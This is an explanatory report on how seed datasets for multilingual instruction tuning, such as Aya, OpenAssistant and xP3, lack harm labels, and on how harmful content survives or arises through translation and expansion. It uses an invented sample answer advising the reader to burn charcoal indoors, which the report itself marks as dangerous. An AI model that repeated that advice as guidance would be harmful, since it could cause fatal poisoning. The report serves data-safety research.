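# Unlabelled harmful content in the seed datasets used to build multilingual instruction data

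## What is a seed dataset, and what does a missing harm label mean?

A seed dataset, or seed pool, is the starting set of examples from which developers make a larger dataset for training a language model. Seed pools tend to be small, and people usually write or correct the examples in them. Developers then expand the pool automatically, often into dozens of languages. Some pools have a harm label, a field stored with each example that records whether someone judged it harmful, and in what way. Other pools are unlabelled. A missing label doesn't indicate whether an example is harmful, but people who reuse the data often treat all of it as harmless.

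### Why builders start from seeds

Developers use the examples for instruction tuning, which means training a language model further on pairs of requests and good answers so that it follows instructions. One pair in the Aya Dataset, a multilingual collection written by volunteers, asks in Portuguese for the capital of the Brazilian state of Bahia. The answer names Salvador and adds that the city dates from 1549 and was Brazil's first capital. The developers give the model the request and adjust its internal weights to make the written answer a little more probable. After training on many thousands of pairs, the model also answers requests that were never in the data. This procedure does not check whether the model should copy an answer, so a dangerous answer changes the weights in the same way as a good one.

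Such pairs are plentiful in English but scarce in most other languages. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), which describes adapting a model to modern Greek, reports hundreds of human-annotated Greek rows in the Aya material, compared with millions of Greek rows that came from machine translation or templates. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports a few thousand Aya instructions in Wolof, a West African language. The developers kept those for testing and trained largely on public instructions that they had translated with Google Translate.

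Volunteers can only partly solve this. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) report in *Aya Dataset* that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered for the project, which ended with 204,114 pairs in 65 languages. Only 79 of those pairs were in Kurdish, and Zulu and Sindhi each had a single contributor. Keita, Diarra and colleagues (2025), who built data for Zarma, Bambara and Fulfulde in *InstructLR*, list the relatively high cost of human-annotated instruction data among the obstacles for such languages. They report that automatic filtering cut the cost of creating their datasets by 88%, since native speakers had to check only the drafts that an automatic checker had flagged or corrected.

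So builders take what native writing they have, or borrow English or French seeds, and expand it. Expansion means making new examples from seeds, and it has a handful of common forms:

- In translation, a program turns each pair into other languages.
- In templating, people write a frame such as "Summarise this text", and software drops existing records into it.
- In rewriting, a language model turns a seed request into a longer, harder or differently worded one.
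- A model can also write a new answer to an old request.
- It can add further turns, so that one pair grows into a conversation.
- And it can invent requests and answers from a plain passage of text, as in *LuxIT* (2025), a Luxembourgish dataset that grew out of Luxembourgish seed text.

The number of new examples made from one seed is its fan-out, and it grows quickly. *Beyond Bilingual Transfer* (2026) started with 50,000 English texts, used a model to write three to five multiple-choice examples from each, and translated the resulting 200,000 or so into Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Including the English versions, each seed text produced about sixteen examples on average.

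### Toxic, harmful and merely sensitive

Toxicity is language that readers or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) judge to be rude, hateful, threatening or sexually explicit. "Only a fool would ask that" is mildly toxic but endangers nobody. Harmful content includes both toxicity and politely worded text that could lead to injury, such as a friendly suggestion to burn charcoal in a closed bedroom for warmth. Following that suggestion could cause fatal carbon monoxide poisoning, yet a filter based on a list of swear words would miss it.

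A question about the early signs of breast cancer is sensitive because the subject is intimate and frightening, but the question is harmless and deserves a proper answer. Automatic tools misjudge such questions fairly often. *CourtGuard* (2026), which describes a system for deciding whether text is safe, lists harmless requests containing sensitive terms among the main reasons the system's verdicts differed from existing labels.

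Developers use labels differently, which makes the labels hard to combine. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) sorts safety-relevant requests into categories, with "Sensitive" as a separate category alongside "Hate", "Erotic" and "Illicit". Someone who merged those labels with another dataset's without reading both sets of definitions could easily count cancer questions as harm.

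How offensive a word is also depends on language and place. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "banana", which some people in South-East Asia use to insult people of Asian descent who they think have given up their own culture for a Western one. It also cites a Chinese word for the penis that can be a swear word in one sentence and praise for someone's talent in the next. Translating either word literally changes how offensive the sentence is, and an English-speaking reviewer who sees only the translation would have no way to notice.

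### A request and its answer need separate judgements

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and offers help with the person's own network, while another starts listing steps. Both request-and-answer pairs contain the same request, but only the second contains a harmful answer.

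The combinations matter because they teach a model different things:

| Request | Answer | Effect in training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless: the capital of Bahia | Harmless: Salvador | Ordinary useful example |
| Harmful: getting into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Harmless: declines, offers help with the asker's own network | Teaches the model to refuse well |
| Harmless: keeping a bedroom warm in a power cut | Harmful: burn charcoal indoors | Teaches dangerous advice, with no warning sign in the request |
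| Harmful: getting into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Harmful: gives the steps | Teaches the model to comply |

Developers deliberately collect pairs like the Wi-Fi request and its refusal. *FanarGuard* (2025), on a safety filter for Arabic, lists a public set of 100,000 jailbreak requests (requests worded to get around a model's safety training), each with a safe answer. A safe answer need not be a refusal; *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) also names prevention and redirection. A cleaning script that deleted every pair with a harmful request would remove all of these pairs but keep the charcoal example.

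The harm label on a request can be a poor guide to the label on its answer. Mishra and colleagues put about 6,000 requests to seven models and collected 41,944 request-answer pairs. The two labels matched in 50.46% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.06. More than half of the requests were labelled malicious, but only 3.66% of the pairs had a harmful answer.

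About five in six of the requests labelled malicious were prompt injections, which are attempts to override a model's instructions and may not ask for anything dangerous. The answers also came from models that mostly responded safely, so the 50% figure cannot be applied to a seed pool in which people wrote the answers. Even so, whether a pair was harmful clearly depended on the answer. Of the 509 requests that drew a harmful answer from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven, so the request alone would have given little indication of which pairs were harmful.

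Whether an answer is harmful also depends on the message it replies to. "That sounds like a good plan" is a kind reply to someone who has decided to go to bed early, but a dangerous one to someone who has decided to stop taking their heart medicine. The labelling rules in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) therefore require annotators to judge each reply in light of the message before it.

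A good record therefore keeps the judgements in separate fields. *WildGuard* (2024), which presents an open moderation tool, uses three: whether the request is harmful, whether the answer refuses, and whether the answer is harmful. Each field takes yes or no, and the two about the answer take "N/A" when there is no answer to judge. *CourtGuard* warns that combining the three into a single verdict loses information. Some answers open with a refusal and then supply the harmful material, which a single "refused" label would hide.

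### Judged harmful, judged harmless, never judged

For each of these judgements, an example may have been judged harmful, judged harmless, or not judged at all. The judge may be a person or a program, and either can be wrong. When two people labelled the same 1,050 pairs for Mishra and colleagues, one marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103. Still, if an example was judged harmless, a later user may be able to examine who or what judged it, the definition used and perhaps an error rate, none of which exist for an example that was never judged.

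An example can pass many checks without ever being judged for harm, because most checking of instruction data concerns language. The native speakers who worked with Keita and colleagues looked at grammar, spelling and fluency, and 42,902 of the 50,000 Zarma drafts went into the dataset uncorrected because the automatic checker passed them. The prompt for the seed instructions did tell the model to avoid sensitive content, which may well help, but it doesn't check what the model then wrote. The filter in *Teaching Nemotron Greek* looks for empty turns, too little Greek, odd lengths, degenerate text and duplicates, so dangerous advice in clean Greek would pass. Aya's written criteria for reviewers covered correctness, clarity and style.

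Researchers who work on toxicity classifiers call data like this positive-unlabelled. A 1 means that an annotator put the text in a category, and a 0 means only that no annotator did. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) states that such zeros are "not necessarily negative". A 0 can therefore mean either of two of the three states, and nobody can tell which from the column alone.

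A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on the blanks. Suppose a pool has N examples, that someone judged J of them, and that H of those turned out harmful. Assume the judgements are right. Then the prevalence, the share of the whole pool that really is harmful, lies somewhere between

H / N and (H + N − J) / N.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, and someone judged 1,000 of them and found 20 harmful. The prevalence of harmful examples is at least 0.2%, if every unjudged example is harmless, and at most 90.2%, if every one is harmful, though nobody would expect the top of that range. If the 1,000 were a random sample, 2% would be a sensible estimate. Reading blanks as "harmless" gives 0.2%, a tenth of that. If nobody judged any examples, the prevalence could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, but reading blanks as "harmless" would give 0%.

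### How "never judged" turns into "harmless"

The invented example below is stored in two ways. The first six fields are the same as those in Cohere For AI's *Aya Dataset*, which has no field for harm.

| Field | Stored with harm fields | Stored without |
|---|---|---|
| inputs | How can I keep my bedroom warm while the power is out? | How can I keep my bedroom warm while the power is out? |
| targets | Bring the charcoal grill inside and let it burn overnight. | Bring the charcoal grill inside and let it burn overnight. |
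| language | English | English |
| language_code | eng | eng |
| annotation_type | original-annotations | original-annotations |
| user_id | a81f… | a81f… |
| request_harm | judged harmless | (no such field) |
| answer_harm | judged harmful: physical danger | (no such field) |

A developer who receives the version with harm fields can use one line of code to drop the pair or replace the answer. The version without them loads just as easily and looks complete, because it has a language, a named annotation type and a contributor.

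People usually misread a missing label as "not harmful" when they combine pools. Say a developer joins a labelled pool to an unlabelled one. In the joined table, the answer_harm column is empty for every row from the unlabelled pool. Many programs handle empty cells badly, so the developer fills them with "no" or 0. A safety filter that removes rows marked "harmful" then removes nothing from the unlabelled pool, though the log correctly shows that it ran on all the data. The next person to receive the file sees a column full of zeros and has no reason to suspect that most of them belong to rows that were never labelled.

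Researchers also label data as benign simply by calling it that, without using any code. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing whether models stay safe through further training, lists the general-purpose Dolly dataset under the setting DOLLY_BENIGN. Dolly contains about 15,000 pairs from employees of the software company Databricks. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) describes training on four ordinary instruction datasets, on medicine, Singaporean culture, code and science, as a "purely benign scenario". Mishra and colleagues counted 1,224 requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public tries out models, as benign because of their source.

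None of this shows that these pools contain harmful text. In safety experiments, "benign" is mostly a reasonable shorthand for "nobody poisoned this on purpose". But people may keep using the label after the experiment, and a builder who translates a "benign" pool into thirty languages may never learn that nobody checked it for harmful text.

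## Which seed datasets record harm, and which do not?

OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written mostly by volunteers, includes people's judgements of hate speech, sexual content, violence and rudeness in its messages. The Aya Dataset covers nearly twice as many languages but has no field for such judgements. Sample records from xP3 and the Aya Collection, two much larger sets that developers made by turning older language corpora into instructions, also lack one. Even OpenAssistant's labels mostly concern toxicity, so polite but dangerous advice could go unmarked in all four datasets.

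### How volunteers built the Aya Dataset

Volunteers on the Aya website could write a new request and answer in their own language, edit an existing pair, or rate somebody else's edit. Singh and colleagues count 138,844 pairs written from scratch and 65,270 edits. Of the edits, 43,641 are revisions of volunteers' originals. The other 21,629, about a tenth of the dataset, began as older material, including machine-translated English datasets. The dataset marks these pairs as edits but has no field for their source.

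Original pairs went into a queue where other volunteers could give them a thumbs up or thumbs down and rewrite them. Another volunteer could then rate the rewrite from 1 (much worse than the original) to 5 (much better) and explain the rating in a text box. The site had no question about whether a pair was harmful.

A bad rating also did not keep a pair out of the dataset. Singh and colleagues report that, for each language with at least 50 contributions, the release includes every original and every edit that changed at least five characters. If a reviewer repaired a dangerous answer, the dataset would have contained both versions. About four in five votes on originals were thumbs up, but the released data omits the votes, so later users can't remove the pairs that reviewers disliked.

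### Was the risk really low?

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the site "did not contain specific flags for toxic, harmful, or offensive speech", and that malicious users could have submitted unsafe text. They judge the risk relatively low because people had checked so many of the entries, and they say that nobody reported hateful, toxic or offensive text during eight months of work. But they concede that there is "no guarantee that every entry was audited", and in the dataset's card they mention only that people checked samples.

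This argument is partly persuasive. Volunteers joined largely out of loyalty to their languages, and some contributed with their grandparents, so they had little reason to fill a dataset with abuse.

The lack of reports is harder to interpret, because it depends on how likely a report was. Suppose the dataset contained n harmful examples, and that each had the same independent chance r of prompting a report. The probability of no reports at all would be

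(1 − r)ⁿ.

If r were 10%, 30 harmful examples would produce at least one report more than 95% of the time, so an absence of reports would be good evidence that the dataset contained few harmful examples. If r were 1%, the same reasoning would only rule out more than about 300 harmful examples, or 0.15% of the dataset. If r were 0.1%, it would only rule out more than about 3,000, or 1.5%.

Nobody measured r. It was probably highest for crude insults in English or Portuguese, which each had more than 80 active volunteers. It may have been close to zero for a polite answer with dangerous medical advice, since the criteria never mentioned harm and volunteers had no button for reporting it. A volunteer could have reported it in the text box or on the project's chat server, but would have had to do so unprompted. Volunteers could also choose to edit film, app and product reviews from older datasets,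 and it would be a little surprising if none of those contained an insult. Perhaps people saw rude text and didn't consider it worth reporting.

Peer review also requires more than one contributor per language. In 12 languages, the five most active people contributed every example. Zulu and Sindhi had only one contributor each, so no other speaker could review or report the originals in the editing queue.

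Singh and colleagues also describe a contributor who misunderstood the format and submitted 3,684 entries in English, Somali and Arabic, using part of a passage as the request and the rest as the answer. They cite this case as a reason the project needed systematic review, but accept that some free-form text probably still reached the final dataset. A reviewer can spot that fault at a glance, but could much more easily miss a wrong dose of medicine in a fluent answer.

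Their discussion of risk mainly covers malicious users, but well-meaning people can write harmful answers too. A volunteer might pass on a family remedy that is poisonous, and a reviewer from the same town might approve it. The argument for low risk is therefore fairly good for open abuse in the languages with dozens of active volunteers, but it is weak for dangerous advice in any language, and weaker still where one or two people did all the work.

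The dataset has not gained a harm label since its release in February 2024. In late 2025 its card listed the same six fields, and the file listing showed that Singh and colleagues had not changed the data files for more than a year. One of the fields, user_id, is still useful for an audit because it identifies the contributor behind each pair. Someone who finds one harmful example can use it to find everything else that person submitted.

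### What OpenAssistant's labels cover

Another open project let volunteers flag harmful text as they worked. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports 161,443 messages in 35 languages, mostly English and Spanish, from more than 13,500 volunteers. Of these messages, 8,576 are machine-written. Each conversation starts with a request and branches into alternative replies. Volunteers labelled the messages one at a time, so a request and its answer have separate judgements.

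Some of the labels are yes-or-no tags, and others are five-point scales. The volunteers' guidelines define the ones closest to harm as follows:

| Label | Type | What volunteers had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Yes or no | Prejudice towards a group that the law protects in Germany, the UK, the US or the volunteer's own country |
| Sexual content | Yes or no | Whether the message contains or requests sexually explicit content |
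| Not appropriate | Yes or no | For a user's message, whether it lacks a clear request |
| Violent to harmless | Scale | Descriptions of explicit violent acts, or text that glorifies, encourages or plays down violence |
| Rude to polite | Scale | Whether the message is dismissive, rude or insulting |

These definitions affect how the labels can be reused. On a request, "not appropriate" means only that the person didn't ask for anything clearly, so it isn't a harm label, although it sounds like one. Volunteers in different countries could correctly label the same text differently for hate speech, because their laws protect different groups.

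The scale that ends in "harmless" is the easiest to misuse, because a volunteer who followed its definition would put the advice to burn charcoal in a bedroom at the harmless end, since it describes no violent act. The volunteer could still mark the reply as bad for being wrong, and the guidelines told people to warn about dangers in medicine and chemistry, but no label identifies advice that could injure someone.

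Even in this pool, some messages were never judged on some labels. The settings that Kilcher and colleagues published called for three reviews of each message. Reviewers were always asked for the full set of labels on opening requests and assistant replies, but on users' follow-up messages they were asked for it in only one review in ten. If that one in ten was chosen independently for each review, about 73% of follow-ups (0.9³) would have gone through all three reviews without anyone being asked for every label. The true share may be different, because volunteers could add labels unprompted and the settings changed during the project. Still, a missing hate-speech tag on a follow-up message can easily mean that nobody considered whether the message contained hate speech.

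### Did OpenAssistant's moderation work?

The site automatically removed messages that several volunteers had marked as spam, and human moderators reviewed those tagged for hate speech or sexual content. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which ranked users by the reports and negative labels on their contributions. Moderators could delete one message or everything a user had written. The project kept deleted messages but did not export them for training.

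To test the moderation, Kilcher and colleagues ran Detoxify, a free toxicity classifier, on 74,781 messages in English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian. Volunteers or moderators had rejected 3,422 of these, and the other 71,359 had stayed in the dataset. The rejected messages had higher average scores in all six of the classifier's categories. They averaged 1.39% for sexually explicit text, compared with 0.177% for retained messages, 1.965% for obscenity, compared with 0.574%, and 0.651% for attacks on a person's identity, compared with 0.121%. These percentages are average classifier scores, not the share of messages that were toxic.

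The gap is good evidence that moderation removed some toxic text. It may understate the effect, because deleting a message also deleted all the replies below it, including harmless ones. But the retained messages could include a few very toxic ones and still have a low average, and the comparison did not have people read a sample to look for them. It also left out the other 30 languages, which account for up to 17% of the messages. Nobody has tested whether moderators in those languages did just as well.

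Kilcher and colleagues also compared the volunteers' tags with Detoxify's scores on 115,153 messages and found that each tag correlated with at least one Detoxify category. One of the three tags they treated as toxicity labels was "not appropriate", which is oddly defined for requests, so agreement on that tag is hard to interpret. They conclude that a classifier like Detoxify isn't enough on its own to decide what belongs in a dataset, since even the deleted messages had low scores on average. Moderators may have deleted many of them for factual errors or poor grammar.

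The deletions make Aya's lack of recorded harm look less reassuring. In the OpenAssistant sample, people rejected 4.6% of messages once they had the tools to do so. Most of those messages may have been harmless, and OpenAssistant may have attracted more trolls than Aya did, but volunteers in an open project did flag content when they had a way to.

The guidelines also barred volunteers from writing requests that an assistant could only refuse. This keeps harmful requests out of the pool, but probably keeps out useful examples of refusals too. Kilcher and colleagues warn that unsafe content may remain in the dataset and recommend their trained models for academic research only.

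WildChat, a collection of real conversations between the public and ChatGPT, stores moderation results for every turn. These results come from automatic tools and are only as accurate as those tools.

### Dolly, Alpaca and Bactrian-X

Three other pools appear often in multilingual data, and all of them originate in English. Dolly's 15,000 pairs cover eight kinds of task, such as brainstorming and summarisation. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generated Alpaca's 52,000 pairs from a small set of hand-written tasks. Bactrian-X uses Google Translate to extend Alpaca and Dolly to 52 languages, for a total of 3.4 million pairs. That is close to 67,000 seeds times 52 languages, so nearly every English seed must have a counterpart in nearly every language.

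Singh and colleagues mention no harm labels or screening for harm in any of the three pools, but they describe each in only a sentence or two, so this is weak evidence that none exists. Each pool's origin gives some idea of what to expect. Databricks employees wrote Dolly for their employer and presumably avoided slurs, but they could still have made medical errors. GPT-3.5 generated Alpaca's answers, so their safety depends on how well the model avoided harmful output.

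When Singh and colleagues built a multilingual test set, two reviewers read 500 of Dolly's requests by hand, about 3% of the dataset. They discarded any that depended on local knowledge, such as a question about American football, and kept 200. They were not screening for harm, but a later user might well take their review as a sign that someone had vetted Dolly.

### What happens to labels when old corpora become instructions

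Long before instruction tuning, researchers built corpora for narrow tasks such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, many with carefully made labels. When developers use templates to turn these corpora into instruction data, the label usually stops being a separate field.

BigScience's *P3 Prompting dataset*, the card for an English collection from an open research project, explains the method with a corpus of sentence pairs. Each pair has a label of 0, 1 or 2, depending on whether the first sentence implies the second, leaves it open or contradicts it. One template puts the two sentences into a question, and another turns the label into the answer the model learns to give, which is "yes" for 0, "maybe" for 1 and "no" for 2.

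The same could happen to a corpus of abusive comments. Suppose one entry is "Only a fool would ask that", with the label "insulting". Three ordinary templates would treat it quite differently:

| Task | Request | Answer | Where the label goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Is this comment insulting? "Only a fool would ask that." | Yes | Into the answer |
| Generate | Write an insulting reply to a question. | Only a fool would ask that. | Into the request |
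| Translate | Translate into Spanish: "Only a fool would ask that." | Solo un tonto preguntaría eso. | Nowhere |

A model learns to recognise an insult from the first pair and to write one from the second. None of the pairs has a harm field that a program could find. For the first, someone could recover the label by working out which template produced the "Yes". For the third, the only way to recover it is to find the original corpus and look up the comment.

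xP3 works on this principle at scale. BigScience's *Dataset Card for xP3* describes a collection in 46 languages and 16 types of task, which developers used to train the multilingual models BLOOMZ and mT0. There is also a version with machine-translated instructions, and its example record on Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets and models, has just two fields, "inputs" and "targets". The input asks in Spanish whether one sentence paraphrases another, and the target is "Sí". The original corpus had a label for that, and here it survives only as a two-letter answer.

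Records in the Aya Collection keep more metadata. Singh and colleagues assembled this set of 513 million pairs from templates and translations, and it is separate from the hand-written Aya Dataset. The record shown in Hugging Face's *Aya Hindi*, a subset of the collection, has an identifier, the source dataset's name, the task type and the template number, but no harm label. If the source dataset did have harm labels, a builder would at least know which dataset to go back to.

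The collection probably omits the original labels from IndicSentiment, a corpus for Indian languages labelled for sentiment rather than harm. Singh and colleagues list it as a translation task. The answer in a translation pair is a translated sentence, with no obvious place for "positive" or "negative", and the record shown for *Aya Hindi* has no field for the label.

Hate-speech labels can only have disappeared in the same way if hate-speech corpora were included, and the Aya Collection seems to have included none. Singh and colleagues name its templated and translated datasets, and none is a hate-speech corpus, judging by their names. Nor are any of the xP3 datasets they list. They chose datasets for variety and complete sentences, and deliberately left out those likely to give one-word answers. A corpus that sorts comments into "hateful" and "not hateful" would have been a poor fit, so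 its absence may have had little to do with safety.

The collection may still contain toxic text. Its sources include sentiment corpora, news articles and two sets of jokes, one of which Singh and colleagues translated into 101 languages. Any of these sources could contain insults that nobody labelled.

According to *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024), an extended version, xP3x, has 680 million examples in 277 languages, of which the team used 168 million for training. In a human audit, at least two reviewers inspected every template and a third broke ties. The reviewers removed half of the English templates and just over a third of the multilingual ones. They looked for very short or empty answers, near-duplicate templates and errors of grammar or structure, and harm was not among the criteria. They also judged templates rather than examples, so a harmful sentence inside a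 well-made template would have stayed in the dataset.

The rule against short answers could even make the problem worse in a corpus with harm labels, because it would tend to remove the template that asks "Is this comment insulting?", which has a one-word answer, and keep the one that asks for an insulting reply. Üstün and colleagues don't report such a case, and they preferred long answers for their quality. But a builder who applies the same rule to a hate-speech corpus should check which templates are left.

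The table sets out what each pool records. "None mentioned" refers to Singh and colleagues' short descriptions.

| Dataset | Languages | Who wrote it | Harm fields | Known screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Dataset | 65 | Volunteers, partly by editing older or translated pairs | None | Peer review for quality; checks on samples |
| OpenAssistant | 35 | Volunteers, plus some machine-written messages | Tags for hate speech and sexual content; scales for violence and rudeness | Volunteers' flags, automatic removal, human moderators |
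| Dolly | English | Databricks employees | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Alpaca | English | GPT-3.5, from hand-written tasks | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Bactrian-X | 52 | Machine translation and a language model, from Alpaca and Dolly | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| xP3 | 46 | Writers of older corpora and of templates | None in the sample record | For xP3x, reviewers removed weak templates |
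| Aya Collection | 114 | Writers of older corpora and of templates; machine translation | None in the sample record | Selection for variety and full sentences; removal of noisy datasets |

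## How does unlabelled material pass from seeds into new data?

The effect of a harmful seed on new data depends on which part of it the builder reuses. Copying and translation usually carry over both the request and the answer. Rewriting a seed or adding turns to it carries over the request, and a model then writes a new answer, which may be safer or more dangerous than the old one. When a model writes an instruction to fit existing text, a harmful passage in that text becomes the answer. Researchers have measured the toxic words that translation adds in 164 languages. For most of the other effects, the evidence comes from how each step works and how models behave in related tests.

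### Inherited and introduced harm

Harmful content in a new example is inherited if it was already in the seed, and introduced if the expansion step added it. Suppose a Spanish answer recommends burning charcoal in a bedroom. If the English seed did too, the harm is inherited, and the seed's other translations probably contain it as well. If the English seed recommended a hot-water bottle, the translator introduced the harm, and the other translations may be fine. Someone has to compare the new example with its seed to tell which happened. This is only practical if the builder kept a lineage record, an identifier that links each generated example to its seed and the step that produced it.

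The table gives the likely effect of each route. Apart from the insults that translation adds, the entries are inferences.

| Route | Harm in the seed's request | Harm in the seed's answer | Harm the step may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copying | Kept | Kept | None |
| Translation | Mostly kept; slang and hints may soften | Mostly kept; slang and hints may soften | Insults and factual errors |
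| Rewriting into a harder instruction | Subject usually kept; rude wording may soften | Lost if a model answers afresh | Demands for more dangerous detail |
| Added turns | Kept as part of the conversation | Kept if the old answer stays in | Follow-ups that press for more |
| New answer from a stronger model | Kept | Replaced | A dangerous answer to a harmful request |
| Instruction written backwards | No seed request | Kept, because the text is the answer | A natural request that leads to the harmful text |

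### Copying keeps the text and can lose the label

Dataset builders often start by merging existing datasets. *Polyglot Teachers* (2026), which compares models as generators of multilingual training data, describes seed pools made from the Aya Collection, WildChat and other public datasets. Such a pool mixes WildChat's screened turns with Aya Collection rows that seem to have no harm label.

*MURI* (Köksal, Thaler and colleagues) describes a dataset of 2.2 million pairs in 200 languages, of which 455,472 come from older instruction sets, including 184,000 from xP3 and 9,486 from OpenAssistant. The paper explains how the team paired OpenAssistant's messages but doesn't mention the volunteers' labels for hate speech or violence. If the new format has no place for those labels, messages that volunteers had labelled enter the new dataset without labels and with their text unchanged.

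### Translation usually keeps harm

*No Language Left Behind* (2022), which presents Meta's translation model NLLB, states that a general-purpose system should translate toxic language faithfully and add none of its own. A translation of the charcoal advice that meets this standard is as dangerous as the original.

*Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) reports that language models often refuse to translate unsafe text, whereas conventional services such as Google's typically translate it. About 5% of the project's data was unsafe, and the developers wanted to keep it because it teaches a model when to refuse. They used a guard model (a language model trained to classify requests and answers as safe or unsafe) to find the unsafe examples, then translated those with Google's service.

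*Translate, then Detect* (2025) describes the same problem with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small Meta model that refused to translate some toxic comments into English. Further training on translation examples reduced refusals in every language tested. Annotators checked a sample of the texts that the original model had apparently refused and found that the retrained model had translated every text in the sample.

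Most expansion is from English into other languages, so the refusal rates may differ. But in an unlabelled pool, the choice of translator can still determine which harmful seeds survive, without anyone deciding which to keep. A refusal may also leave a gap in the data or, if the script doesn't check for refusals, an apology stored as the "translation".

Translation can lose some of a text's harmful meaning even when the translator cooperates. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025), on the colloquial English of Singapore, warns that translation may lose toxicity that is implicit or depends on context. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, also lists the loss of harmful or toxic intent as a problem with some translated safety datasets. Developers who need to keep the harm have to insist that translations preserve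 it, as *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) did for its safety data in 60 languages. Blunt instructions probably survive translation better than slang or innuendo because their harm is in the literal meaning.

### How often does translation add toxicity?

Added toxicity is toxic language that appears in a translation but not in the source. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) used NLLB to translate 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages. The sentences came from HolisticBias, a test set that inserts descriptions of people into templates to produce sentences such as "I am a disabled parent." They then searched each translation for words on a list of toxic terms in that language.

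The word lists flagged none of the English sentences and between 0% and 5% of the translations, depending on the language. The rate was below 1% in all but 13 languages. It exceeded 2% in Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin. The maximum was 5% partly because the team had excluded languages with higher rates, judging their word lists to be faulty.

Native speakers then checked every flagged sentence in eight of the output languages, counting Simplified and Traditional Chinese separately. In Simplified Chinese, 29 of the 49 flags were false alarms, as were 427 of 1,192 in Western Persian. False alarms were much rarer in Basque (45 of 4,802 flags) and Kinyarwanda (313 of 5,264). Excluding false alarms, about 1% of the translations into each of those two languages contained added toxicity.

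The model mistranslated some harmless words as toxic ones, as when "gangly" became a Catalan insult that means "bastard". It also added toxic words that had no source in the English, such as a vulgar French noun in its translation of "I love being chubby". Costa-jussà and colleagues estimated how much each output word depended on the English sentence. For 45.6% of the toxic words, the dependence was above their threshold, which suggests mistranslation. The rest were more likely to have been added without a source.

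These rates probably overstate what would happen to ordinary instructions, because HolisticBias contains many descriptions of bodies, disabilities and sexual orientation, for which many languages have offensive near-synonyms. When the same team checked translations of FLORES-200, which has more formal sentences, the native speakers confirmed only five toxic items, four in Kinyarwanda and one in Simplified Chinese. However, a word list misses hostility that contains no listed word. HolisticBias includes sentence templates such as "I hate [group]", and the English list flagged none of them.

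Later work has reduced added toxicity but not eliminated it. *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues, 2023) reports a method that removed roughly 25% to 95% of the added toxicity in a newer Meta system, depending on the subject matter and on whether the system handled speech or text. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), on translation for 1,600 languages, still treats added toxicity as a critical fault. It also defines deleted toxicity, where the output has fewer toxic items than the source, but focuses on added toxicity because users complain about it more. As a result, researchers know much more about how often translation systems add toxicity than about how often they delete it.

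Translation can also introduce harm without any rude words. In *MIDB*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues cite an average error rate of around 30% when Google Translate converted Alpaca into five low-resource languages. Most such errors are presumably harmless, but a wrong number in an answer about medicine could do harm. Their language experts also found text that was correct for another country but not for the reader's. An accurate Greek translation of an English answer that recommends dialling 911 would give a reader in Athens an American emergency number.

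### How M2Lingual expands Aya seeds

In *M2Lingual*, Maheshwary, Yadav and colleagues (2025) combined copying, rewriting, new answers and added turns in one pipeline. They took 100 random pairs from the Aya Dataset for each of 70 languages, or 7,000 in total. They also took six examples per language for each of 17 tasks from the Aya Collection, or 7,140 in total. They chose Aya partly because its annotators had approved a high proportion of the examples, but that approval was not a judgement about harm.

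GPT-4 then rewrote each Aya Dataset request using six general prompts, which asked for a version that was transliterated, in another dialect, shorter, deeper, more concrete, or in need of more reasoning. This made 42,000 planned rewrites. Each Aya Collection request went through nine prompts written for its task, for another 64,260. None of the six general prompts mentions harm, but some of the task prompts could easily introduce it. One asks for "bias or personal opinion" to be added to an article, and another asks for slang in a joke.

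In the last step, GPT-4 extended all the rewrites from the Aya Dataset, and about 35,000 of those from the Aya Collection, into conversations of up to six turns. To write each user message, it received the rewritten request and one of 21 kinds of follow-up, such as a clarification, a harder question or a change of topic. To write each reply, it received the whole conversation so far.

The expansion improved the trained models, so builders have good reason to copy the method. On a multi-turn test scored from 1 to 10, Mistral-7B, a small open model, averaged 5.04 after training on the seeds alone, 5.56 with the rewrites and 6.54 with the conversations as well. When Maheshwary and colleagues replaced the rewrites with a similar number of untouched Aya pairs, the score was more than a point lower.

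### What the pipeline does to two harmful seeds

Two seeds from earlier serve as examples here, the harmless question about a cold bedroom with the charcoal answer and the request for a way into a neighbour's Wi-Fi.

The rewriting prompts contain only the seed's request, so GPT-4 would never see the charcoal answer. It would probably give sound advice on keeping warm in the dozen or so examples generated from this seed. But M2Lingual's full file also includes the original seeds, so it still contains the charcoal answer. The seeds could have been left out, since a model trained without them scored 6.57 on the multi-turn test, slightly above one trained on the full dataset, although its score on maths problems was 18 rather than 22.

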